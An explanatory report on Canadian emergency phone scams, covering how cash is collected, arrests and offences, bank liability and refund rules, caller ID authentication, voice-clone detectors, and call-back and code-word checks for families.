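In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, because fraudsters can empty an account quickly. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (2026) warns that money sent to them is often difficult or impossible to recover. Many criminals evidently accept the risk of a traceable payment. In 2024, Canadians reported losing $154 million by wire transfer and $36.7 million by Interac e-Transfer, a service for sending money by email or text message. Those figures come from *Regulations Amending the Financial Consumer Protection Framework Regulations* (2026), the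 federal finance department's proposal for new bank rules, published in the Canada Gazette.

Cash also limits how much a group can take, since few people can walk out of a branch with $100,000. Gold is one way around this limit, as a case in Kingston, Ontario, shows. On 28 April 2026, someone came to an elderly victim's home and collected $5,500 that was supposed to help a grandson. According to Kingston Police (2026), the suspects then tried to get the victim to wire $100,000 to a gold store for gold bars. The bank would have seen a payment to a shop, and a courier could have collected the bars, which are harder to trace than a transfer. The police describe this as an attempt but don't say what stopped it.

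### Who gets arrested

Collectors are easier to catch than callers. A caller can work from another province behind a false number, but a collector has to visit an address that the victim can give to the police, perhaps in view of a doorbell camera. If the group asks for a second payment, the collector may return after the victim has discovered the fraud. A group can also replace a collector more easily than it can replace a skilled "lawyer".

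Some groups hire a delivery company instead of sending their own collector. Police in Niagara Region, in southern Ontario, described two such cases in November 2026.

In the earlier case, a Pelham resident got a call on 3 September from someone posing as their nephew. The caller said police had arrested him while an acquaintance was driving him home, and he needed bail. Lavoie (2026) reports in *Milton teens charged after victim from Niagara Region defrauded in ‘grandparent scam’* that a worker from a legitimate delivery company collected the cash and took it to a suspect without knowing what was in the package. The "nephew" called again the next day and asked for more money for legal expenses, much as McCaw's callers did. The victim withdrew the money but needed a different pickup time, and phoned the real nephew before the courier could collect it.

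Detectives worked out that someone in the Milton area, west of Toronto, had ordered the courier. They arrested two teenagers from the town on 7 and 8 November. The 17-year-old faces ten charges, including attempted fraud and possession of more than $5,000 in proceeds of crime. Several others concern drugs and counterfeit money. Police charged the 16-year-old with fraud under $5,000, possession of proceeds under $5,000 and attempted fraud. No court has tested the allegations.

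The second victim, in Welland, heard almost the same story on 27 October, including the drive home with an acquaintance. McGinnis reports that another unsuspecting delivery worker took the package to the suspect. Toronto police arrested a 34-year-old man on 20 November. He is charged with fraud and possession of property obtained by crime, both under $5,000. The charges remain unproven, and neither news report links the two cases.

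Hiring a delivery company keeps the group's members away from the victim's door, but the order records who requested the pickup and where the package went. In these two cases, whoever received the package was most exposed to arrest, and the courier was a witness. If McCaw's courier worked for such a company, its records could help police in the same way.

The Winnipeg police have said less about how they found their suspect. On 27 February 2026, a caller posing as a justice official told a person in their eighties to pay or a relative would go to jail, and a man came to the home for the money. According to the Winnipeg Police Service's *Suspect identified and arrested for local grandparent phone scam* (2026), officers arrested a man and a woman on 17 March. They charged the man, a 24-year-old from Quebec, with fraud under $5,000 and two counts of breaching probation, and released the woman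 without charge. The police don't say whether he collected the money, and the case may still be before the courts. The Kingston police announced no arrest when they described the gold case.

None of these announcements identifies the people who ran the schemes. Tracing the money to them requires a laundering investigation, which takes longer than tracing a courier order. CP24's *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases* (2026) reported in September that an international watchdog had found progress in Canada but wanted more investigations and prosecutions of complex cases.

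### The offences, and whether a cloned voice matters

Canada's Criminal Code has no separate offence for emergency scams. The obvious charge against a caller is fraud under section 380, which covers anyone who uses deceit, falsehood or other fraudulent means to deprive a person of money. The maximum sentence is 14 years if the amount exceeds $5,000, as each of McCaw's payments did. It is two years for smaller amounts.

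A caller may also commit identity fraud under section 403, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The offence requires impersonating a real person, living or dead, so posing as Mike fits it much better than posing as an invented lawyer. Prosecutors can also charge people who agreed to the plan with conspiracy, even if they never spoke to the victim.

A courier is guilty of possessing property obtained by crime only if they knew where it came from, so a delivery worker who thinks a package holds documents commits no offence. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, however, a court can treat someone who suspected the truth and deliberately didn't ask as if they had known. Someone who accepts several hundred dollars for a short trip, gives the householder a false name and passes the envelope to a stranger in a car park would have trouble claiming ignorance. A courier who knew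 the plan could also face the fraud charge, and anyone who moves or converts the cash to hide its origin may be guilty of laundering.

None of these offences depends on how the caller produced the voice, since lying is deceit whether the caller uses a cloned voice or does an impression. Cloning could still matter under section 402.2, which makes it a crime to obtain another person's identity information for use in a fraud. The Code's definition of that information includes a "voice print", but it is less clear whether a clip of someone chatting in a video counts as one. Cloning could also affect the sentence. A judge can give a longer sentence for a fraud that involved more complexity or planning, and researching and cloning a relative's voice might qualify.

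Police therefore have little legal reason to prove that a caller used AI, which may help explain why public evidence of it is scarce.

### What a teller can notice and do

A teller can't hear the phone call but can see whether a withdrawal is unusual for that customer. If someone who normally takes out $200 wants several thousand dollars in cash that day, the teller has reason to talk to them about it. Other signs are a customer who stays on the phone at the counter, is visibly distressed, or gives an explanation that sounds rehearsed. McCaw's second visit should have stood out more than her first, because she was borrowing to get cash shortly after another large withdrawal.

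The teller could ask who the money is for and how it will reach them, since asking "Is this a scam?" is unlikely to work on someone who believes her brother is in jail. If the customer mentions bail and a courier, the teller can explain that courts don't send couriers and suggest phoning the relative from a quiet office. The teller could also offer a bank draft, a kind of cheque that the bank guarantees. A real lawyer or court clerk could accept one made out to them, so if the customer says that only cash will do, the person asking for it may be a scammer.

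Callers prepare for such questions, so Madeline, the woman in the CBC story, had an answer ready about her son's business. A teller who accepted the first plausible answer would have learned nothing, but a request for the business's name or an offer to pay it directly might have been harder to deflect.

The money in a deposit account belongs to the customer, and a bank that refuses to hand it over without good reason may be breaking its contract with her. With a line of credit, the bank is lending its own money, and credit agreements often let it reduce or withdraw the limit. The bank also has a practical reason to ask questions, since a customer who has just lost her savings may struggle to repay.

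The finance department's figures give a rough idea of what these conversations would cost. It values a customer's time at $36.40 an hour and that of a senior bank employee at $59.48, which is probably more than a teller earns. Five minutes of both costs:

(36.40 + 59.48) / 12 = $7.99

At that price, 750 conversations would cost just under $6,000, the amount of McCaw's first withdrawal. Preventing one loss of that size would cover the cost, even if the other 749 customers had good reasons for wanting cash. This doesn't count the annoyance to those customers, some of whom would resent explaining how they spend their money.

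### Does training staff work?

The best-known study of staff training evaluated BankSafe, a programme that the American organisation AARP developed for banks and credit unions. Over six months, researchers at Virginia Tech compared employees who had taken the course with employees who hadn't, and AARP published the results in 2019. The trained employees reported about four times as many suspected cases of financial exploitation and saved about 16 times as much money.

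The comparison group makes this study much better evidence than a count of frauds stopped. But the course taught people to recognise and report suspected exploitation, so some of the increase in reports may reflect better record-keeping. A few large withdrawals can also strongly affect the amount saved, so the figure of 16 is less reliable than the general finding that training helped. The study covered many kinds of exploitation, including theft by relatives, which may be easier for a teller to spot than a scam in which the customer has learned a cover story.

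In the United Kingdom, branch staff who suspect that a customer is withdrawing money for a fraudster can also call the emergency number and expect the police to come promptly. This scheme, the Banking Protocol, began in London in 2016 and later spread to every police force in the country. A uniformed officer may persuade a victim who has dismissed a teller's doubts, and may catch a courier on the way to the house. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, has credited the scheme with preventing tens of millions of pounds of fraud a year. That industry figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of those customers would have changed their minds anyway, or how many went to another branch the next day.

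Training the public is harder to assess. Winnipeg police gave presentations called Just Hang Up to more than 300 people in March 2026, and 89.8 per cent of those who answered a survey afterwards said they could recognise a telephone scammer. Six respondents said they had previously complied with a scam caller. The survey measured confidence a few minutes after a talk, and people who felt confident then may still panic when a grandson seems to be crying on the phone.

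### Who bears the loss in Canada

A customer who withdraws cash and gives it to a fraudster normally bears the whole loss. Canadian law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, unless the customer was grossly negligent. Most banks have also signed a voluntary code that protects debit card users in circumstances beyond their control. The Canada Gazette notice says banks may hold customers fully liable for other fraudulent transactions, including payments they were deceived into authorising.

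The law treats McCaw's withdrawal differently from a stolen-card purchase because she gave her bank a genuine instruction and received the cash she asked for, while a card thief gives the bank an instruction the customer never gave. Someone outside the bank lied to her about what would happen to the money afterwards. The withdrawal rule can look harsh beside the credit card rule, since both customers are victims of a crime.

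McCaw borrowed $6,250 from a line of credit, and the fraud doesn't cancel that debt, so the bank loses money only if she can't repay it. Interest adds to her loss for as long as she owes the money. At an assumed rate of 8 per cent, it would cost her $500 a year before she repaid any of the principal.

A court can order a convicted offender to repay victims, but this helps only if the police find the offender and the offender still has money. Otherwise, the victim can only try to show that the bank handled the withdrawal badly.

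She has to complain to the bank first. If she rejects its answer, or 56 days pass without one, she can go to the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI), an independent body that handles bank complaints at no charge to the customer. OBSI considers what would be fair, based on factors including the account agreement and good banking practice. For a cash withdrawal, the dispute is likely to be about what the staff saw and asked. The bank would have a stronger case if its records showed that a teller had warned the customer than if they showed two out-of-character withdrawals and no questions.

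OBSI can recommend compensation but can't force a bank to pay it. In February, the Ontario MP Lianne Rood asked the government in a written question, the House of Commons of Canada's *Q-888* (2026), whether it planned to give OBSI binding powers or require refunds for fraud victims. Experts who assessed federal complaint bodies for the Consumers Council of Canada's *Think Consumers* (2026) gave OBSI the best overall grade, a B+, even without those powers.

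### The federal measures in December 2026

In autumn 2025 the federal government announced new anti-fraud duties for banks, a national strategy and an agency to investigate financial crime. As of early December 2026, none of these measures had given a victim like McCaw a right to compensation.

The bank duties are the furthest along. They became law on 26 March 2026 in the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), but the cabinet must still set the date they take effect. The finance department has proposed 1 July 2027. Banks will have to train staff who deal with customers to detect fraud. They will also have to write down how they decide that a transaction is suspicious and whether to suspend it. The Act's definition of fraud includes transactions that a customer authorised "as a result of coercion or deception", which seems wide enough to cover a withdrawal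 at a counter, including one from a line of credit.

But the Act doesn't require a refund. A bank must have criteria for deciding whether a victim is entitled to a remedy, and the bank chooses those criteria. A policy that offered nothing to people who withdrew cash themselves could apparently comply.

Other parts of the package would do little about cash. Customers will be able to lower the withdrawal limits on their deposit accounts, which could protect someone who knows she might panic. Under the draft regulations, though, the bank must raise the limit again without delay once it has confirmed her identity, so a frightened customer with identification could undo her own precaution at the counter. The limits also don't apply to lines of credit. A separate rule requires banks to get consent before switching on a payment feature, but it covers electronic transfers and exempts cash machines.

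The department's estimate of the benefits reflects this. It expects the regulations to save consumers $2.9 billion over ten years, at a cost of $611 million. To get there, it assumes that 10 per cent of customers will turn off e-Transfers and 25 per cent will turn off wire transfers, and that this will prevent only unauthorised payments, which it puts at 38 per cent of losses. With its projected losses for 2027, in millions of dollars, a full year's saving would be:

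(651 × 0.10 × 0.38) + (2,700 × 0.25 × 0.38) = about 281

That sum excludes cash and payments by customers whom a caller tricked. The department says the delay added by the rules might stop a few of these customers from paying, but it considers the effect too small and uncertain to count.

The new reporting duty may be more useful for understanding cases like McCaw's. For each fraud, a bank would have to record how the criminals contacted the victim, how the money left, whether the bank delayed or stopped the payment, and how much it refunded. The draft has no separate entry for AI, but banks would have to report the "tactic" used, which could include a cloned voice if the regulator asked for it. The first reports, covering 2028, are due by 15 May 2029, and the summary for the finance minister will be confidential.

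The strategy is still mostly a plan. Department of Finance Canada's *Government of Canada launches consultations on first ever National Anti-Fraud Strategy* (2026) announced a four-week consultation starting on 30 March. The Government of Canada's *National Anti-Fraud Strategy Discussion Paper* suggests common duties for banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms. A company that broke them could have to reimburse customers for losses caused by the breach. The paper's examples for banks include warnings before large transfers and alerts when a customer adds a new payee, but none is specific to cash.

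The federal budget of November 2026 also promised to let the telecommunications regulator require fraud prevention measures (Collins, 2026, *Budget 2026*). A month later, the Consumers Council of Canada observed that the budget's fraud promises depended on laws the government had not yet written.

The Financial Crimes Agency can't operate under its own law yet. Parliament of Canada's *Financial Crimes Agency Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to a House of Commons committee on 18 June 2026, and House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-29* (2026) would have it take effect a year after royal assent. Even if the bill became law in December 2026, the agency couldn't start work under it until December 2027. The government has proposed $352.7 million for the agency over five years, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Minister Champagne highlights Spring Economic Update measures to fight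 financial crimes* (2026). The agency will investigate complex money laundering, organised crime and online scams, so it is unlikely to take up a single loss of $12,250, though it might pursue a group responsible for hundreds of such losses.

### Refunds in Britain and Australia

The United Kingdom has the best-known refund rule. Since October 2024, banks and other payment companies have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 from each reimbursement. They can also refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

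The rule covers transfers between UK accounts through the Faster Payments and CHAPS payment systems, but not cash. A British customer who withdrew money for a courier, as McCaw did, would have no claim under it, but probably would if they had sent the same amount to the fake lawyer's account.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which took effect on 1 July 2026, made banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms legally accountable for preventing scams (Gupta, 2026, *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention*). Customers can seek compensation if a company's failure to meet its duties caused their loss, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

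| Rules | When a deceived customer gets money back | Cash given to a courier |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, December 2026 | When the bank agrees, sometimes after an OBSI recommendation | Customer normally bears the loss |
| Canada's proposed framework | When a company's breach of its duties led to the loss | Unclear; the examples for banks concern electronic payments |
| United Kingdom | In most cases, up to £85,000 | Not covered |
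| Australia | When a company's breach of its duties led to the loss | Could depend on what the bank had to do at the counter |

### Should banks have to pay?

The main argument for making banks pay is that it gives them a stronger incentive to prevent fraud, for example by training tellers or delaying suspicious payments. Which?, the British consumer organisation, wants the UK to keep compulsory refunds for this reason. Banks can also spot a pattern across thousands of accounts, while most victims are dealing with this fraud for the first time.

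The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC, 2026) told the government that some victims' liabilities could jeopardise their whole livelihood, and that liability should be central to the National Anti-Fraud Strategy. FAIR Canada, which represents investors, called for mandatory redress and fines. The Canadian Association of Retired Persons (CARP) asked for enforceable duties with deadlines and consequences for failure in its *National Anti-Fraud Strategy Consultation Response* (2026).

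In 2024, industry groups representing banks opposed the finance department's anti-fraud proposals, which included more liability for unauthorised payments. They preferred a voluntary approach in which each bank would choose its own measures. The department rejected this because losses kept rising despite the banks' existing efforts. Reported fraud losses reached $704 million in 2025, but the rise alone doesn't show that the banks' measures failed, since losses might have risen faster without them.

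Other arguments against automatic refunds are better. Banks would recover much of the cost from other customers through fees or lower interest on savings. They might also question or refuse so many payments that ordinary banking became a nuisance. Some customers might take less care if they expected a refund, although this objection seems weak for emergency scams, where the victim is thinking about a relative in jail rather than a refund.

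Cash losses are harder to verify than transfers. A transfer leaves a record of where the money went, so a bank can check at least part of the customer's story, but its record of cash ends with the withdrawal. A dishonest customer could withdraw $6,000, keep it and report a courier who never came. Investigators might find calls on the customer's phone or a delivery order, but the bank would often have to choose between paying false claims and treating genuine victims as suspects.

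If banks must refund transfers but not cash withdrawals, they have more reason to scrutinise transfers, and fraudsters have more reason to ask for cash. People who prefer a teller to online banking would get the least protection.

A rule based on fault suits cash better than an automatic refund. The bank would pay if its staff ignored clear warning signs or skipped questions its own policy required, but not if they asked and the customer repeated a story the caller had given her. The bank could prove what happened with a short note made at the time. Under this rule, McCaw's claim would depend largely on whether anyone at the counter asked what the money was for, especially on her second visit.

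## Whether the phone or the network could have warned her

A teller could step in only after the call had persuaded McCaw. Her phone and her carrier both handled the call, so either might have warned her during it. CP24 doesn't name the phone or the carrier, but it is still possible to work out what warnings an Ontario phone user could have had that July.

### Caller ID authentication

Caller ID can be spoofed because the phone displays whatever number the caller's side of the network sends. Since 30 November 2021, Canada's telecom regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), has required carriers to use STIR/SHAKEN to combat spoofing. The name is short for Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs.

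When someone makes a call, their carrier compares the number with what it knows about the customer and attaches a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. Carriers get the certificates they need for signing through a national governance body. The receiving carrier checks the signature and may show a tick or the words "Valid number" on the phone.

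The signature includes one of three levels of confidence, which the CRTC (2021) calls attestation:

- Level A means the carrier has identified the customer and confirmed their right to use the number.
- Level B means the carrier knows where the call started but can't confirm the right to the number.
- Level C means the carrier knows only where the call entered its network.

Level A is good evidence that the number is genuine if the carrier is honest. TELUS warned the CRTC in 2021 that some carriers might be tempted to give level A without checking, because their customers would worry about unanswered calls.

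Even a correct level A rating doesn't identify the speaker, because the system doesn't examine the sound of the call. Mike, a man imitating him and a clone of his voice would all get the same result if they called from the same phone. A fraudster calling from his own number can get a tick. The crash story could also have explained why the call came from an unfamiliar number.

The check is more useful if the callers falsely displayed Mike's own number, but even then McCaw would have seen only a missing tick, not a warning. According to an undated Bell guide for business phones, Canadian carriers don't display a "Failed" result and aren't entitled to block a call because of a low attestation level.

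Many genuine calls have no tick either. Fido's *STIR/SHAKEN caller ID identification* says a missing tick doesn't necessarily mean spoofing, because the other carrier or the customer's own phone may not support the feature. It also says iPhones show the result in the call history, which is too late to help during the call. According to TELUS, a call can be verified only if it travels over internet-based networks the whole way. Older equipment along the route removes the signature, and the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* describes this as a leading cause of unsigned calls in the United States.

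Coverage in Canada has improved. The CRTC (2025) reported that carriers were, on average, authenticating the "vast majority" of their internet-based voice calls, although some were only beginning to replace older networks. An older version of Virgin Plus' *What is STIR/SHAKEN and how does it work?* excluded calls that Rogers, Fido and Chatr mobile customers made from Smiths Falls, McCaw's town. The newer list in Bell's *What is STIR/SHAKEN* includes Ontario without that exception.

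Sometimes the phone shows no number to check. The National Institute on Ageing's *How One Quick Call Saved a Retiree from a Costly “Grandparent Scam”* describes a panicked call, with no caller ID, to Lina Ellsen, a retired school trustee.

In November 2026 the Ontario Provincial Police advised people in eastern Ontario to "never trust caller ID alone". The warning, published in Hometown TV12's *OPP East Region Remind People About Fraudsters* (2026), was about callers posing as bank staff, but it applies just as well to a caller posing as a brother.

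### Tracing the call afterwards

The regulator can also trace a spoofed call back through the carriers that handled it. In a March decision, the CRTC (2026) required voice carriers to take part from 25 June, about five weeks before McCaw's call. Each carrier must name the company that passed the call to it, normally within two business days.

Tracing can't warn anyone during a call, and carriers are only required to keep call data for ten days. If the call came on 30 July, that minimum period ended around 9 August, three days after CP24 published the story. A trace may also fail if the call came from abroad, because the CRTC doesn't require Canadian carriers to forward tracing requests to foreign ones. The CRTC can send such requests itself, but it considers a timely answer unlikely.

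### How a synthetic speech detector reaches a verdict

A synthetic speech detector examines the sound of a recording or part of a live call and outputs a score. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly standard design. A neural network divides the audio into short slices and describes each one with 1,024 numbers, called features. It learned which features are useful from a large collection of real and synthetic speech. The detector then calculates weighted averages of the features across the clip and measures how much they vary. A final network turns this summary into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning the clip is more likely to be synthetic.

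Other detectors use a different scale. Those in the Microsoft study *On Deepfake Voice Detection* produce one number in favour of "synthetic" and another in favour of "real", and take half the difference:

score = 0.5 × (synthetic − real)

If the two numbers are 3 and 1, the score is 1. Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the software raises an alarm. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this clip, but a threshold of 1.5 would not. Lowering the threshold catches more clones but also flags more real people.

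Researchers often report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when the threshold is set so that it misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real clips. This makes detectors easy to compare but can overstate how well they would work in practice. One Microsoft detector had an equal error rate of 3.8 per cent on most of a test called ASVspoof 5, but it missed 33.8 per cent of the fakes when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1 per cent of real clips.

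### Recent benchmark results

*ASVspoof 5* (2024) introduced that test for a research competition, and scores have improved quickly since. The competition's best single system had an equal error rate of 5.56 per cent, according to *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025). Lin and colleagues reached 1.4 per cent in July 2026, after training partly on data released with the test. By November, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh had reported 0.14 per cent for their own company's detector in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026).

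A detector's average error rate can be well below its rate on particular cloning methods or test sets. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall error rate of 3.60 per cent on ASVspoof 5, with rates for individual cloning methods ranging from 0.48 to 7.74 per cent. Lin and colleagues' detector had an error rate of 1.5 per cent across the 14 test sets in *Speech DF Arena* (2025), a public leaderboard, and 7.0 per cent on the hardest set.

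Detectors can also do badly on fakes unlike those they trained on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on fakes that people had circulated in 2024. A standard measure of how well free detectors separate real clips from fakes was 48 per cent lower on this audio than in earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

A newer comparison from Podonos, a company that evaluates voice software, shows how much current products differ. The *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* uses 4,524 short English clips, half of them synthetic, with the correct answers kept private. Each detector uses the threshold its maker chose. The table gives some of the October 2026 results, as Selvarajan and colleagues reproduce them.

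| Detector | Real clips wrongly flagged | Synthetic clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (free to download) | 0.4% | 58.6% |

Neural Defend's detector made three mistakes in the test, so the best software is now very accurate on clips like these. But the real voices came from recordings of people reading aloud, which sound little like a frightened man on a mobile phone. Podonos has also made versions of the clips that imitate phone calls, though nobody had published results for them by November.

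### Detectors on phone calls

*SONAR* (2025) tested a detector on audio with progressively fewer of the high frequencies that phone lines remove. The detector's equal error rate rose from about 6 per cent towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although the narrowest setting kept less of the voice than a phone line does. Retraining the detector on similarly limited audio restored most of its accuracy.

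Lin and colleagues similarly cut their overall error rate from 5.4 to 1.5 per cent by adding simulated phone compression, lost data, background noise and echo to the training clips.

The Microsoft study has the most relevant results for a call like McCaw's. Eighty people role-played genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre, choosing their own cloning software for the fraudulent ones. With false alarms on 1 per cent of genuine speech, the best all-round detector caught between 76 and 88 per cent of the clones, depending on how the cloned voice entered the call. Those figures average decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech, so they give some idea of how a detector might do with a caller who spoke only a few sentences.

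Detectors can also mistake real voices for fakes. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* attributes its detectors' poor results on ASVspoof 5 to compressed genuine speech. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that heavier compression raised error rates, and that some compression methods mainly led detectors to misjudge real speech. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector flagged 82 per cent of real recordings as fake after software had cleaned up the sound. A real relative calling from a noisy street could therefore set off a false alarm.

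To warn someone during a live call, a detector has to analyze speech as it arrives. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most detectors are designed for complete recordings and that researchers have done little work on streaming audio. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, found that conversational speech was consistently the hardest to protect. They advise against relying on a detector alone for high-stakes decisions.

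An Ontario phone user was unlikely to have one of these detectors checking her calls in July 2026. Selvarajan and colleagues describe the buyers as banks, call centres, carriers and online platforms. Even a perfect detector would not have flagged a human impressionist, and McCaw might have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the caller was Mike.

### Watermarks

Some voice-generation companies add a watermark to their audio, a pattern that people can't hear but software designed for it can detect. Finding one in a recording of the call would have been strong evidence of a clone, and might have led investigators to the company whose software generated the voice.

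A missing watermark would not prove whether a voice was human or cloned, because human speech has none and neither does speech from software that doesn't add one. The phone line could also damage a watermark, and a detector built for one company's watermark may not recognise another's.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if it checks every call, because few calls use a cloned voice. Suppose, with invented figures, that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of clones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other calls. About 99 per cent of its alarms would then be false.

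Out of a million calls, 100 use a clone and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 other calls. The share of alarms that are right is:

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Someone who gets five calls a day would have about 18 false alarms a year and a real cloned call about once every five and a half years. She would probably have learned to ignore the alarm long before a cloned call set it off.

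Catching more clones would hardly help, because 100 correct alarms would still be outnumbered by 9,999 false ones. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which Neural Defend's detector achieved on clean clips, there would be about 1,000 false alarms per million calls. If the detector also caught almost every clone, roughly one alarm in 11 would be correct.

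Checking fewer calls can help even more. Suppose that 200,000 of the million calls come from numbers not saved in the phone, including 80 of the 100 cloned calls. Suppose also that the caller asks for money in 1,000 of those 200,000, including 60 of the cloned ones. The same detector, with its original error rates, would then give these results:

| Calls checked | Cloned calls among them | Clones caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
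|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 200,000 from unknown numbers | 80 | 76 | 1,999 | 4% |
| 1,000 from unknown numbers with a request for money | 60 | 57 | 9 | 86% |

The detector is equally good in the first and last rows, but its alarms are more believable in the last because 6 per cent of the calls it checks are clones, compared with 0.01 per cent in the first. However, it catches only 57 of the 100 cloned calls instead of 95, because it never checks 40 of them. Someone also has to notice the request for money, and by then the "relative" may already have handed the phone to the "lawyer". The software would need to have checked the "relative's" voice earlier in the call.

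A request for money from an unknown number is a reason for caution whether or not the voice is cloned. Software that could recognise such a request might not need to test the voice.

### Phone software that listens for a scam

Google's Scam Detection feature works this way. A language model on the phone checks the conversation for patterns typical of fraud. If a scam seems likely, the phone displays a warning, makes a sound and vibrates. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery.

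This approach suits an emergency scam better than a synthetic speech detector does, because the caller's words can reveal the scam even if the voice is human. The "lawyer" who spoke to McCaw had to mention bail and money. Google hasn't published a list of the scams its software recognises, so it is uncertain whether a demand for bail would trigger a warning.

Some Ontario residents could use the feature in 2026. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, it works in Canada on Pixel 9 and later phones, except the Pixel 9a, with a Canadian SIM card. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced it for the Samsung Galaxy S26 series, but only in the United States. The feature is off by default, so the owner of a suitable phone has to know about it and turn it on.

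Google applies it only to calls that its system has already flagged as possible scams, and never to calls with the user's contacts. This should reduce false alarms, for the same reason as in the invented example. But if McCaw's phone had shown Mike's saved number, the software might have treated the call as one from her brother and not checked it.

There is little public evidence about the accuracy of Google's Scam Detection. Google warns that it is "not 100% accurate" and can't detect all scam calls, but gives no rate for missed scams or false alarms. It says its newer on-device model did better than others in its own testing, but gives no figures. Google's count of more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month doesn't measure accuracy, because it covers everything its Android protections blocked or flagged, including any mistakes. Google also describes a Californian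 man, Majik B., who hung up on a fake bank employee after a warning appeared. His case shows that a warning can work on someone who is already half convinced, but not how often it does.

The feature reduces privacy because software monitors a private conversation. Google says the phone does all the processing and doesn't store the audio or a transcript or send them anywhere. This is much less intrusive than uploading calls to a company's computers, though users have to trust Google's description. The other person on the line hasn't agreed to the monitoring. The phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes to tell both people that the feature is on, but this does little to inform a caller who doesn't know what the beep means.

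McCaw might have ignored a warning because she was afraid for her brother. But if it had appeared while the "lawyer" was speaking, she could have thought about it on the way to the bank. If the demand for another $6,250 also came by phone, the software could have warned her during that call too.

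## How a family can verify a call and what to do after paying

McCaw found out that the story was false by phoning her brother, without using any software. If she had made that call before the courier first came, she would have kept all $12,250.

CP24 recommended such a call in its story, along with a family code word. York Regional Police also suggest asking something only the relative would know. The person who gets the call can also check with someone else in the family.

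### Calling the relative back

A call-back means hanging up, finding the relative's number in the phone's contacts or an address book, and dialling it. It works whether or not the caller used a voice clone, because it goes to the relative's own phone and doesn't depend on the voice.

Calling back also works when the fraudsters have spoofed the caller ID, because spoofing only changes the number displayed on the incoming call. If McCaw dialed Mike's number herself, her carrier would look up which network serves it and send the call there. The earlier call doesn't affect that lookup, so she would reach the real Mike even if the fraudsters had displayed his number.

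She has to call a number she already had. If the callers displayed a number of their own, tapping it in her call history would reach them again, as would calling any number the "lawyer" gave her. McKnight's Senior Living, a US trade publication, reports on a simulated scam involving 644 older adults. Of those who phoned a number supplied in a letter or email, 71 per cent went along without scepticism, compared with 50 per cent of those who answered a call. The people who phoned may have been more trusting to begin with, but calling the supplied number didn't protect them.

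To defeat a proper call-back, a fraudster would have to take over Mike's number, for example by persuading his carrier to move it to another SIM card. That is a lot of work to target one family, and Mike might notice that his phone had stopped working. An easier trick works on some landlines, where the line can stay open briefly after the person who received the call hangs up. The fraudster plays a dial tone, and the victim dials while still connected to the first call. Calling back from a different phone avoids this.

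A more ordinary problem is that the relative doesn't answer. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at a US retirement community. Many already phoned relatives to check suspicious stories, but some pointed out that this wouldn't help if they couldn't reach anyone right away.

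A brother who doesn't answer his phone could be in custody or in a meeting, but a frightened person may take his silence as confirmation that he was arrested. She could text him, try his partner or workplace, or look up the number of the police service supposedly holding him and call it. Ontario courts don't send couriers to collect bail, so she can safely refuse to pay one while she waits for an answer.

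Some callers try to prevent the check by staying on the line. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call in May to Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian mother. A man claimed that a drug cartel had her daughter, ordered her not to speak, and directed her for five hours while she wired US$5,400 to Mexico from several places. She phoned her daughter, who had been at work all along, only when nobody appeared at the supposed release point.

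Hanging up on a supposed kidnapper feels more dangerous than hanging up on a lawyer. A text to the daughter, or a note passed to a clerk at one of the wire transfer counters, might have exposed the fraud without ending the call.

A call to check the story can prevent a loss even after the voice has convinced someone. Lina Ellsen, a retired school trustee, thought the caller sounded familiar and asked, "Luke, is that you?", which gave him her nephew's name. According to the National Institute on Ageing, one quick call saved her from a costly loss.

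### Agreeing on a code word

A family can choose a code word in advance, preferably in person, and agree that anyone asking for emergency money must give it. The word shouldn't be a pet's name or anything else a stranger could find online. The person receiving the call asks for the word without giving hints.

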